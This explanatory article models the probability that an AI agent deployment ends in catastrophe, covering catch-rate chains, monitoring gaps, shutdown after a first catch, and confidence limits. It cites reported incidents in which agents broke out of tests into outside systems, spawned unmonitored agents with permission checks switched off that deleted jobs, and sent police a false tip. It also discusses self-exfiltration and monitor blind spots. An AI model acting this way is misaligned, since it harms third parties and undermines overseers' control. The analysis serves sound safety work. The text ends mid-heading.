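# Combining uncertain inputs into the probability that an AI deployment ends in catastrophe

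## What goes into a risk figure for an AI deployment?

A risk figure for an AI deployment is an estimate of the probability that the deployment ends in a specified kind of catastrophe. The deployments considered here involve AI agents, which are systems that work on a task over many steps and can take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing files. The catastrophe has usually never happened, so past records are of little help in estimating its probability. Analysts instead build the figure from quantities they can at least partly measure or argue about, such as how often an agent tries something harmful and how often its overseers stop it.

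Developers and regulators want the figure mainly for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, supporting evidence, and the arguments that connect them. For an agent that could do very great harm, the main claim may have to be numerical, such as that the chance of catastrophe during this deployment is below 1%. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by the UK AI Security Institute, bases a claim of this sort partly on conservative extrapolation from tests to deployment.

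Other industries already work with limits of this kind. The US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, convert this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft years, and they want AI risks expressed so that they can be compared with a threshold in the same way. Some proposals for AI would depend on comparing a numerical risk estimate with a limit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which third-party assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

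Safety engineers normally consider probability and severity together, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives one reason to use probability alone for existential catastrophe. The severity appears infinite, so the usual assessment is problematic even when the probability is negligible. British safety regulation eases this difficulty with the principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Another approach is to specify the catastrophe in advance and estimate only its probability.

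The technique for estimating the probability of events that have never happened comes from nuclear engineering. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led an effort to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident when none had ever occurred. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Your Book Review*, he calculated the probabilities of the chains of component failures and other factors needed for a disaster. Murray and colleagues apply this approach to AI by multiplying the frequency of the triggering events by the probability that the whole sequence follows and by the size of the harm.

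Splitting the figure up also helps people find out what they disagree about, since two experts whose totals are a hundredfold apart may differ on only one input. Experts differ greatly on how likely AI systems are to escape human control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the disagreement to differing views on future capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. These correspond roughly to how often an attack would succeed, how often an agent would try one, and how many chances it would get.

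### The five inputs

A basic version of the calculation needs five inputs. The right-hand column gives invented values for a hypothetical company that runs an agent on its internal systems for one year. They are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Input | Definition | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | Moments in the deployment when an agent's action could in fact lead to the catastrophe under study | 1,000 a year |
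| Attempt rate | Share of opportunities at which the agent tries the harmful action | 1% |
| Miss rate | Share of attempts that nobody detects and stops in time; one minus the catch rate | 5% |
| Transfer discount | Allowance for test results not carrying over to deployment, as a factor on the miss rate | 2 |
| Attack success rate | Share of uncaught attempts that cause the catastrophe | 10% |

An agent usually has far fewer opportunities to cause a catastrophe than the number of actions it takes. An agent that tidies a spreadsheet on an isolated machine can't cause one, while the same agent with the password to a live database perhaps can. Opportunities also have to be counted in the same unit as the attempt rate. If testers measure attempts per task and the analyst multiplies by the number of individual commands, the result is too high by a factor equal to the number of commands per task.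 This mistake is easy to make with published results. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and found 17 different units of attempt, from a single use of a tool to a minute of clock time.

An attempt is an action of the harmful kind, whatever its cause. Bouke likewise counts an out-of-scope attempt by the action's target, regardless of intent. An attempt rate of, say, 1% describes an agent under certain instructions and on certain tasks, and isn't a fixed trait of the agent. In one experiment that Bouke re-analyses, agents overstepped their authority in 62% of runs when the constraints on them had degraded, and in none once the researchers restored the original boundary, even though the tools for overstepping it still worked just as well.

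Attempts and successes need separate numbers because an attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to oversight, such as an outdated password or a mistake by the agent. Bouke likewise splits the chance of an out-of-scope effect into the probability that the agent makes an attempt and the probability that the attempt takes effect. Two of the studies in the audit measured both. In one, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so about half of the attempts succeeded. In the other, agents made an attempt in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3, or about 13% of the attempts. A tester who recorded only the effects would have seen 41% in the first study and 12% in the second, and might have concluded that the agents in the second were much better behaved, even though both groups were about equally willing to try. At most 11 of the 102 evaluations included enough data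 to separate attempts from successes.

Multiplying the probability of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds gives an exact result only if both refer to the same context, as Bouke stresses. If the attempt rate comes from a test with weak barriers and the success rate from a test with strong ones, their product may not describe any real deployment. Both probabilities also depend on the agent and its surroundings together, since what an agent tries depends on what it finds available, and whether it succeeds depends on what it chose to try.

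Analysts must also count each safeguard only once. If a locked permission defeats some attempts and the testers record those attempts as caught, the lock has already lowered the miss rate. An analyst who also lowers the attack success rate because of the lock counts it twice. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) likewise warn, about their own multiplicative formula for agent risk, that overlapping controls need a joint model.

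The transfer discount differs from the other inputs because it corrects one of them, the miss rate. Testers measure the miss rate on staged attempts, and real ones may be harder to spot. A factor of 2 doubles the miss rate, so 5% becomes 10% and the catch rate falls from 95% to 90%. Halving the catch rate instead would be a far harsher correction, cutting it to 47.5% and multiplying the misses more than tenfold. The miss rate can't exceed 100%, so if it was 5% in tests, the factor can't exceed 20.

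### From the inputs to a probability

Multiplying the inputs gives the expected count, written λ (lambda), which is the average number of catastrophes that they imply for the deployment:

λ = opportunities × attempt rate × (miss rate × transfer discount) × attack success rate

In the invented example, the agent has 1,000 opportunities in the year and makes an attempt at 1% of them, which comes to 10 attempts. Overseers miss 5% of attempts in tests and twice that share in real use, so on average one of the ten gets through. One uncaught attempt in ten succeeds. That leaves

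λ = 1,000 × 0.01 × (0.05 × 2) × 0.10 = 0.1

or one catastrophe per ten such years, on average.

An average is not yet a probability. It can exceed 1, for one thing, and a probability can't. To get from one to the other, take a single opportunity. The chance that it leads to catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 in 10,000, and the chance that it passes off harmlessly is 0.9999. For the whole year to pass off harmlessly, all 1,000 opportunities must do so, and the chance of that is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, about 0.905. When each single chance is small, e^(−λ) gives practically the same answer, where e is the constant 2.718…, the base of natural logarithms. The probability of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

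probability = 1 − e^(−λ) = 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

This step assumes that the rates stay the same all year and that, given those rates, the outcome at each opportunity is independent of the others. Whether these assumptions hold also determines whether risk keeps accumulating over a longer deployment.

For small values, the expected count and the probability are nearly equal, and people often use one for the other without much harm. The difference grows at larger values. An expected count of 1 corresponds to a probability of 63%, and an expected count of 3 to 95%.

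The formula can also be used to work out what a risk limit would require. If a regulator allowed a probability of 1%, the expected count would have to fall to about 0.01, a tenth of its value in the example. The company could do this by cutting the miss rate in tests from 5% to 0.5%, by removing nine in ten of the opportunities, or by making smaller cuts to both. These options all reduce the calculated risk by the same amount, though some may be much easier to achieve, or to prove, than others.

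### What a catch rate consists of

Of the five inputs, the catch rate is probably the easiest to misread. AI companies use monitors, separate AI models that read the records of an agent's actions and flag whatever looks suspicious. Flagging an attack does not by itself stop it, so a company whose monitor flags 95% of staged attacks can't simply enter 95% as the catch rate.

The research organisation GovAI looked at how OpenAI and Anthropic assess offline monitoring, meaning review that takes place after the agent has already acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from 2026, recommends that companies report separately what fraction of an agent's output the monitors cover, what fraction of staged attacks reaches a human reviewer, and what fraction of those the reviewers escalate. The second of these contains two steps, because later filters can discard a transcript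 that the monitor has flagged. That makes four links in all:

catch rate = share monitored × share flagged × share passed to a reviewer × share recognised

GovAI's summary gives no percentages for the links. With illustrative values of 90%, 95%, 90% and 90%, the monitor would see 900 of 1,000 attempts and flag 855. About 770 of those would get past the filters to a reviewer, who would correctly identify about 693. The overall catch rate would be 69%, although the monitor flags 95% of the attempts it sees.

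In the invented deployment, a miss rate of 31% instead of 5%, doubled by the transfer discount, would raise the expected count from 0.1 to about 0.61 and the probability from 9.5% to 46%. For the full chain to reach the 95% that the example assumes, each of the four links would have to work about 98.7% of the time. Murray and colleagues note a similar difficulty in safety cases with quantified claims, where high confidence in the top claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it.

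Each share in the chain has to be measured on the attempts that remain after the previous step. If a company tests its monitor and its reviewers separately, and each recognises 90% of the staged attacks, multiplying the two rates gives 81%. But the same tenth of the attacks may be too subtle for both. The reviewers would then recognise everything the monitor sends them, and the true figure for the pair would be 90%. The company can find the true figure only by following the same attacks through the whole chain.

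The companies have published more about some parts of the chain than others. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks reach a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees flagged on their own, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) add in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80%, while noting that it has not extensively evaluated the summary and human review stages.

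The first link, coverage, is the share of attempts that are monitored. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored, but the formula needs the share of attempts. If half of all attempts fell within that unmonitored 0.1%, the first link would be 50%. Charnock and colleagues recount that when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved. (OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to evaluations of this type.) Records can also be incomplete: METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that investigated the incident on site at OpenAI, estimated that around 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Given these gaps, an illustrative 90% for the first link seems plausible.

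GovAI also wants companies to report the time lag before detection. An attempt counts as caught only if someone stops it before it does damage. If reviewers were in time for 80% of the attempts they recognised, the 69% would fall to 55%. The tolerable delay depends on the catastrophe. An agent can delete a database in seconds, but slow sabotage of a research project might take months to do harm, so review the following week could be soon enough. Real delays can be long. In one case in Bouke's audit, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026 and the company detected it on 11 August, 54 days later.

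### Errors near the top of the scale

Lowering the catch rate from 99% to 98% doubles the share of attempts that go uncaught, from 1% to 2%, and so doubles the expected count. In the invented example, with everything else unchanged, this raises the probability of catastrophe from 2.0% to 3.9%. A one-point drop in the middle of the scale, from 51% to 50%, has little effect, raising the probability from 62.5% to 63.2%.

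The risk formula multiplies its inputs, so only the relative size of an error matters. An error of one percentage point changes a miss rate of 50% by a fiftieth, but it doubles a miss rate of 1% or reduces it to zero. It therefore makes sense to state and compare miss rates, which go into the calculation, even where developers advertise catch rates. Better oversight also makes the remaining error harder to measure. Over 100 staged attacks, catch rates of 98% and 99% differ on average by one missed attack.

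The risk figure is just as sensitive to the attempt rate, because that rate is small. An analyst who estimates it at 1% when it is really 2% is also off by a factor of two.

### Chance and parameter uncertainty

The figure of 9.5% treats all five inputs as exactly right. Even if they were, no amount of further testing could reveal in advance whether the catastrophe will happen. If the company could run the same year 1,000 times, about 95 of the runs would end in catastrophe, and the difference between those runs and the rest would be due to chance. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty, which Kutej and Rass (2026) define in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* as randomness in a system that persists even under complete information.

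In practice, nobody knows the exact inputs. The true attempt rate might be 0.1%, which would make the probability about 1%, or it might be 10%, which would make it 63%. Not knowing the true value of an input is called parameter uncertainty. It is a kind of epistemic uncertainty, which means uncertainty from lack of knowledge. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives an example from hydrology, a number in a model of surface water runoff that has one fixed value the modellers don't know. More data can narrow down a number like that, and more data about an agent can narrow down its attempt rate, but it can't remove the element of chance in what happens once the rate is known.

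Kutej and Rass list redundancy and design margins as ways to manage chance, and data collection and better models as ways to reduce lack of knowledge. If a company's 9.5% figure comes from well-measured inputs, the company has to change the deployment to lower it. If the figure depends on a guess at the attempt rate, the company might do better to test first, and the results could move the figure a long way in either direction.

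Kutej and Rass also treat ignorance as a separate condition, in which people don't know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms and can't give even a plausible range. A route to catastrophe that nobody has thought of is one example. None of the five inputs includes such a route, so measuring them more precisely doesn't account for it.

Chance and parameter uncertainty also have different effects when there is more than one deployment. If ten companies run the same agent in the same way, their outcomes may differ by chance, but all ten share one unknown attempt rate. If that rate is higher than they assumed, it is higher for all of them.

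## Do small risks always add up over a long deployment?

The standard calculation treats the risk per task as known and assumes that the deployment continues whatever the agent does. Under those assumptions, if an agent does a million tasks a year, even a tiny risk per task makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. Without them, the answer can be very different.

### Many independent tasks

The calculation for the 1,000 opportunities in the invented year works for any number of independent tasks. If each of N tasks ends in catastrophe with probability p, the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

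probability = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that the agent in the invented example does a million tasks a year, and that 1,000 of them offer an opportunity. The expected count is still 0.1, now spread over a million tasks, so p is 1 in 10 million and the formula gives 9.5% as before. Other values of p give very different results for the same million tasks:

| Risk per task (p) | Expected count | Probability of at least one catastrophe |
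|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 in a million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The probability falls short of the expected count because some imagined years contain several catastrophes, and each such year counts only once.

A thirtyfold increase in p, from the first row to the third, turns an unlikely catastrophe into a near certainty. Watching a few thousand tasks wouldn't be enough to tell the two agents apart, since both would almost certainly get through them without a catastrophe. Running an agent for longer has the same effect as raising p. If p is 1 in 10 million and the agent does a million tasks a year, the probability of catastrophe passes 50% during the seventh year, provided that nothing about the agent or its work changes.

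### When all tasks share one unknown risk

In practice the company doesn't know p. Suppose it thinks 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely. A tenfold error in each of two inputs would be enough to produce this hundredfold gap.

The probability of catastrophe over the year is 9.5% if the lower value is the true one and practically 100% if the higher value is. The two cases are equally likely, so the correct figure is the average of these two probabilities, or 55%. Averaging the two values first, which gives about 5 in a million, and then putting that average into the formula gives 99.4%, which is too high.

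The shortcut would be right if each task's risk were drawn independently at random, because about half a million tasks would then be high-risk in any year. In the company's case, either all the tasks are high-risk or none are. The expected number of catastrophes is about 5 either way, but when the tasks share one risk, nearly all of those catastrophes fall in the half of cases where p is high. Any catastrophes after the first don't raise the probability of having at least one.

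Calculating the probability of catastrophe from the average p either overstates it or gets it exactly right. This follows from Jensen's inequality. When a curve flattens out as it rises, the average of its values at several points can't be higher than its value at the average point. The probability of catastrophe follows such a curve, climbing steeply as p rises from zero and then leveling off near 100%. Raising p from 5 in a million to 10 in a million adds less than one percentage point, while lowering it from 5 in a million to 1 in 10 million removes 90.

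How much this matters depends on the length of the deployment. With the same two values of p:

| Tasks | Average p inserted | Outcomes averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 32% |
| 1 million | 99.4% | 55% |
| 10 million | practically 100% | 82% |

The shortcut does no harm for a short deployment, but for a long one it hides that, as far as the company knows, the agent is either fairly safe or almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

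The right-hand column rises slowly after the first million tasks because surviving them is evidence that p is low. If p were 1 in 100,000, a company would get through a year without catastrophe only about once in 22,000 tries, so a company that does can nearly rule that value out. Its risk for the next million tasks is then 9.5%, compared with 55% for the first million. This doesn't reduce the risk in the first year, when in half the cases the company would learn the true value from a catastrophe.

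The probability of at least one catastrophe also depends on whether companies share an agent. If ten companies each give the same agent 100,000 tasks, that probability is again 55%. If each company used a different agent, with its own unknown p equally likely to be either value, it would be 98%.

### When the first catch ends the deployment

In the invented example, the agent makes ten attempts a year and overseers catch nine of them. The 9.5% figure assumes that the company leaves the agent running after every catch, which is hard to imagine if the agent really is attempting something catastrophic. Suppose instead that the company shuts the agent down for good after the first catch.

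Each attempt now has one of three outcomes. Overseers catch 90% of attempts (after the transfer discount), which ends the deployment. Of the 10% they miss, a tenth succeed, or 1% of all attempts. The remaining 9% fail undetected, and the agent carries on until its next attempt.

Write P for the probability that catastrophe comes before the first catch. It can come at the current attempt, with probability 0.01. Or the current attempt can fail unnoticed, with probability 0.09, after which the agent is back where it started and the probability is P again. So

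P = 0.01 + 0.09 × P

which gives P = 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%. In general,

probability = success / (success + caught)

where both terms are probabilities per attempt. Strictly, this holds for an agent that keeps trying until one or the other happens. Over a year with ten attempts on average the difference is negligible, since only about one such year in 9,000 would contain neither a catch nor a catastrophe.

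Stopping at the first catch thus lowers the risk from 9.5% to 1.1%. Almost all of the remaining risk is from the first attempt, which has a 1% chance of success and comes before the company has any reason to act.

The number of opportunities and the attempt rate no longer appear in the formula, so once an agent makes more than a few attempts, further ones hardly add to the risk. When attempts are rare, stopping helps much less:

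| Attempt rate | Attempts a year, on average | Deployment continues | Deployment ends at first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.0% | 0.66% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 63% | 1.1% |

So if the company really would stop, an analyst doesn't need to know whether the attempt rate is 1% or 10%. The catch rate still matters a great deal. With the illustrative 69% catch rate worked out earlier for a full chain of monitors and reviewers, and the misses doubled as before, the risk is 14% with stopping and 46% without.

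The model depends on assumptions that may well fail in practice:

- **Overseers recognise what they have caught.** If they take half of the attempts they block for ordinary mistakes and leave the agent running, the risk rises from 1.1% to 2.2%. If they misread nine in ten, it is 6.3%.
- **The response is fast and complete.** If the agent, or a copy of it, keeps running for 54 days after the first catch, it makes about 1.5 further attempts and the risk is 2.6%. (OpenAI took 54 days to detect its agent's entry into the Australian statistics portal.) If the company restarts the agent unchanged after each catch, the risk returns to 9.5%.
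- **No single attempt does irreversible harm before anyone reacts.** If a fifth of the catches come too late to prevent the damage, the risk is 3.1%.

The model also keeps all the rates fixed and covers only one deployment. Risk that stops growing within one deployment can still add up across several. A company that ran ten agents in succession, each with the same rates and each shut down at the first catch, would face a total risk of about 10.5%.

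### Would a catastrophe take several attempts?

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains a verbal argument of the same kind. It covers "reversible threats" from the company's internal use of its own models, except diffuse sandbagging, in which a model quietly underperforms across many tasks. Anthropic argues that a model causing such harm would probably make several attempts, that many of them would happen where the company monitors, and that the company would probably detect at least one and then probably limit the harm.

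Here compounding works in the overseers' favour. If each attempt has an independent 25% chance of review, the chance of reviewing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the more thorough of Anthropic's two monitors reads a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions from the most common coding tools. For other internal traffic with signs of tool use, the sample is 0.2%. At that rate, the chance of reviewing at least one of ten attempts is 2%, and it would take about 350 attempts to reach a 50% chance.

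These two rates understate actual coverage, because a simpler monitor reads all output from the common agent tools that contains extended reasoning and forwards whatever it flags. An attempt with many actions also has many chances to be sampled. But a monitor may fail to flag an attempt that it reads.

A conclusion that depends on four probable steps may not be probable itself. For example, if each step had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, there would be a 66% chance that all four held. At 80% each, the chance would be 41%.

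A more serious difficulty is that several attempts may share one blind spot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that overseers catch 90% of an agent's attempts, and a 50% chance that they catch none because the agent works somewhere the monitors don't reach. The average catch rate is 45%. Treating ten attempts as independent at that rate gives a 99.7% chance that overseers catch at least one, but the true chance is 50%.

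The effect on the risk is just as large. Putting the average catch rate of 45% into the stopping model gives a risk of 11%, while averaging the risks from the two cases gives 32%. Using the average catch rate therefore makes the deployment look safer than it is. Jensen's inequality now works in the opposite direction because the risk falls steeply at first as the catch rate rises, then levels off.

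*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case of this kind. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents, also unmonitored, with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletion. More attempts by the same agents would not have made the monitors any more likely to detect them, since the agents ran outside monitoring. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks.

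### Would anyone act on what they saw?

A different objection, from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is that Anthropic already detects some kinds of misalignment in its models and tolerates them. Detecting a dangerous attempt would therefore help only if the attempt stood out from the misbehaviour the company has come to expect.

In the model's terms, Mowshowitz is questioning whether overseers recognise what they have caught. The importance of his objection depends on what happens to the attempts they misread. If a safeguard blocks those attempts anyway, the earlier figure applies, and misreading nine in ten raises the risk to 6.3%. But much of Anthropic's monitoring takes place after the agent has acted, when an attempt that reviewers see and dismiss has already gone ahead and so counts as a miss. If overseers could stop only the attempts they recognised, and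 recognised one in ten of those they now catch, the risk would be 42%.

Events in 2026 give the objection some support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both problems in its system cards, which are its reports on model testing, but it still had not contained the models well enough. Once it recognised the break-ins, it changed its containment and monitoring.

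Anthropic found three of the break-ins only by searching old transcripts, and Mowshowitz points out that events at OpenAI had prompted the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January 2026. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained the fourth break-in, which the company found only after identifying the missing set in August. In the stopping model, each of these break-ins would count as a miss, because nobody stopped it at the time.

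The models were being tested, and their instructions described a simulation without internet access, so they had no obvious reason to hide what they were doing. The delay is therefore more worrying for detection in general, though it may be less informative about ordinary internal use, which Anthropic monitors differently. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which suggests that such incidents are rare. A low attempt rate is reassuring, but it also weakens the argument from several attempts, because an agent that rarely tries gives overseers few chances to catch it before it succeeds.

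Mowshowitz's objection shows that the 1.1% figure depends on how often a caught attempt leads to a shutdown, which ordinary monitor tests don't measure. It doesn't show that detection is useless. A company could measure the shutdown rate by staging attempts without warning its reviewers and counting how often they ask for the agent to be stopped.

### Harm from a single action

A catastrophe that takes only one action is a harder case. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4 claimed strong reassurance against harm that would require a long plan, carried out reliably and without detection, but "less reassurance" against harm from one-off actions.

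The stronger claim rested partly on Opus 4's limitations. The model often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, so Anthropic expected that any attempts at complex sabotage would fail visibly often enough for people to notice the tendency and revise their assessment.

This argument gets weaker as agents improve. In the invented example, suppose a tenth of an agent's uncaught attempts succeed. If nobody shut it down, it would need 100 attempts, on average, to succeed once, and overseers would catch 90 of them. If every uncaught attempt succeeded, it would need only ten attempts, on average, and overseers would catch nine. The risk in the stopping model would rise from 1.1% to 10%. Anthropic expected that relatively near-future models might be able to subvert many of the assessments and safeguards it was using.

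The August 2026 report addresses irreversible threats under a separate claim, with a narrower argument. Anthropic thinks the most likely ones are a model copying itself out of the company's systems or running persistently inside them without permission, and argues that it would probably contain either before catastrophic harm followed. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and he sees no reason to assume the consequences would be mild if its most capable internal model did.

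If copying out is irreversible, we need to estimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds without being caught. That chance is 1% in the invented example. Shutting the agent down after a catch prevents only later attempts.

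## What do tests with few or no failures show?

The rates in the invented example are assumptions. A real company would have to estimate them from tests, and tests for dangerous behaviour often find few or no failures. The rate can be above zero even when a test finds no failures. An agent that tries something harmful in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without trying once.

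### Confidence limits and the rule of three

If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so a test with no failures is strong evidence against it. Lower rates are still plausible. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5%, for example, would get through 300 runs without a failure 22% of the time.

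The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation at 95% confidence, which gives 3 divided by the number of clean runs. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table with the same numbers from guidance attached to the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. For the lowest safety level, software that acts only on demand needs 300 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, or 460 at 99%. For the highest level, it needs 300,000 or 460,000.

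If the test does contain failures, the 3 rises to about 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two. One failure in 300 runs is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.6%. Fixing the fault doesn't bring the number back to 3. As Daniels and Tudor point out, 10,000 hours without a failure are much better evidence of reliability than 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten repairs, even though no known defects remain in either case. Developers have to restart the count of failure-free runs after a repair, and the same presumably applies to an AI company that retrains its agent after each failure.

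If many companies calculated 95% upper confidence limits this way, at least 95% of the limits would be above the agents' true failure rates. The probability that one particular agent's rate is below its limit can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the agent before the test.

The invented deployment has a risk of 1 in 10 million per task. To show that the risk is no higher than that just by counting catastrophes, the company would need 30 million tasks without one, which is thirty years of its operations.

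### Three break-ins in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first disclosure of the break-ins by its Claude models, reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. These were runs in which Claude "could have obtained" internet access, and in some of them it may never have had it. Mowshowitz therefore overstates the disclosure by describing the runs as 141,006 occasions on which the AI had open, unintended access to the internet.

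Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. If the true rate were at the lower limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more incidents, and if it were at the upper limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Statisticians call these limits exact because they are calculated directly from the binomial distribution, without the bell-curve approximation that works badly for rare events.

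Another 10,000 runs of the same kind would have a 19% chance of at least one incident at the estimated rate, 4% at the lower limit and 46% at the upper. Even after 141,006 runs, the upper limit on the rate is fourteen times the lower.

That range accounts only for chance. Among other weaknesses, the count depends on how well Anthropic searched its old transcripts, and the first search missed the set containing the fourth break-in. If that set was small compared with the rest, counting four incidents would move the range to between 0.8 and 7.3 per 100,000 runs, and the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 further runs to between 7% and 52%. If a search detects only half of the incidents in the transcripts, the true rate is twice the measured one, however many runs the search covers.

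The result also depends on what counts as an incident. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic later found milder cases in which its models acted on live websites in unintended ways. One model exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins, and a count of break-ins can reasonably leave them out. But an analyst who chooses the definition after seeing the cases can change the rate substantially.

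The choice of denominator matters even more. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of one in 47,000. Four incidents in the 481 million transcripts of Anthropic's wider search is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower. Most of those extra transcripts probably offered no opportunity for a break-in, so the second rate is of little use for estimating how often an agent breaks in when it has the opportunity. The first rate may be too low for the same reason. If only a tenth of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, the rate per opportunity would be ten times higher.

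The runs are also clustered. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation in the same exercise. Treating the six as independent gives a range of 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000, which is narrower in relative terms only because it counts one situation four times. The separate incidents were also linked, since Anthropic reports that all four occurred in tests built by one outside partner, with a misconfiguration that left the internet reachable.

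If 300 clean runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the agent always behaves the same way on the same task, the company has only 30 independent results, and the rule of three gives a limit of 10% instead of 1%. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks from AI agents, accounts for this kind of clustering by resampling whole tasks. It draws 76 source tasks at random, with repeats allowed, keeps every run from each, and recalculates the failure rate. Doing this 5,000 times gives a range that reflects how much the tasks differ. The method doesn't help when a test has no failures, because every resample of clean runs is also clean and the range shrinks to zero.

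Finally, the runs involved a mixture of models doing hacking exercises without the safeguards included in the company's products. The 4% to 46% range therefore applies to further runs of the same mixture under the old containment. How far such results carry over to other uses is a separate question, and Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

### Updating a prior

Bayesian methods produce a probability for the rate itself. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what she believes about the rate before the test, and combines it with the results to get a posterior. For a failure rate the most convenient prior is the beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives each rate p a weight proportional to

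p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

If the test then produces f failures and s clean runs, the likelihood of that result is proportional to p^f × (1 − p)^s. Multiplying the two expressions just adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with parameters a + f and b + s. Its mean is

(a + f) / (a + b + f + s)

The prior thus has the same effect as an earlier, imaginary test with a failures and b clean runs.

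Analysts who don't want to favour any answer commonly use one of two priors. The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats all rates between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Jeffreys' prior, with a = b = ½, gives more weight to rates near 0 or 100%. After three incidents in 141,006 runs, the two priors give similar chances of at least one incident in 10,000 further runs, 24% with the uniform prior and 21% with Jeffreys'.

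They also roughly agree about what 300 clean runs show. The upper 95% limit for the rate is 0.99% with the uniform prior, the same as the rule of three gives, and about 0.6% with Jeffreys'. But now suppose that the company goes on to 30,000 similar runs. With a uniform prior, the chance that m further runs are all clean after n clean ones is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

which here is 301 / 30,301, or 1%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 99%. With Jeffreys' prior it is 90%.

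These figures are alarming for an agent that has never failed, but they largely reflect the priors. A uniform prior gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance, before any testing, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. After 300 clean runs, that chance is still only 3%. An agent needs a rate well below 1 in 10,000 to have a good chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. An analyst who adopts the uniform prior because she has no opinion has in effect ruled out a very safe agent before testing begins.

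### Some belief that the agent cannot fail

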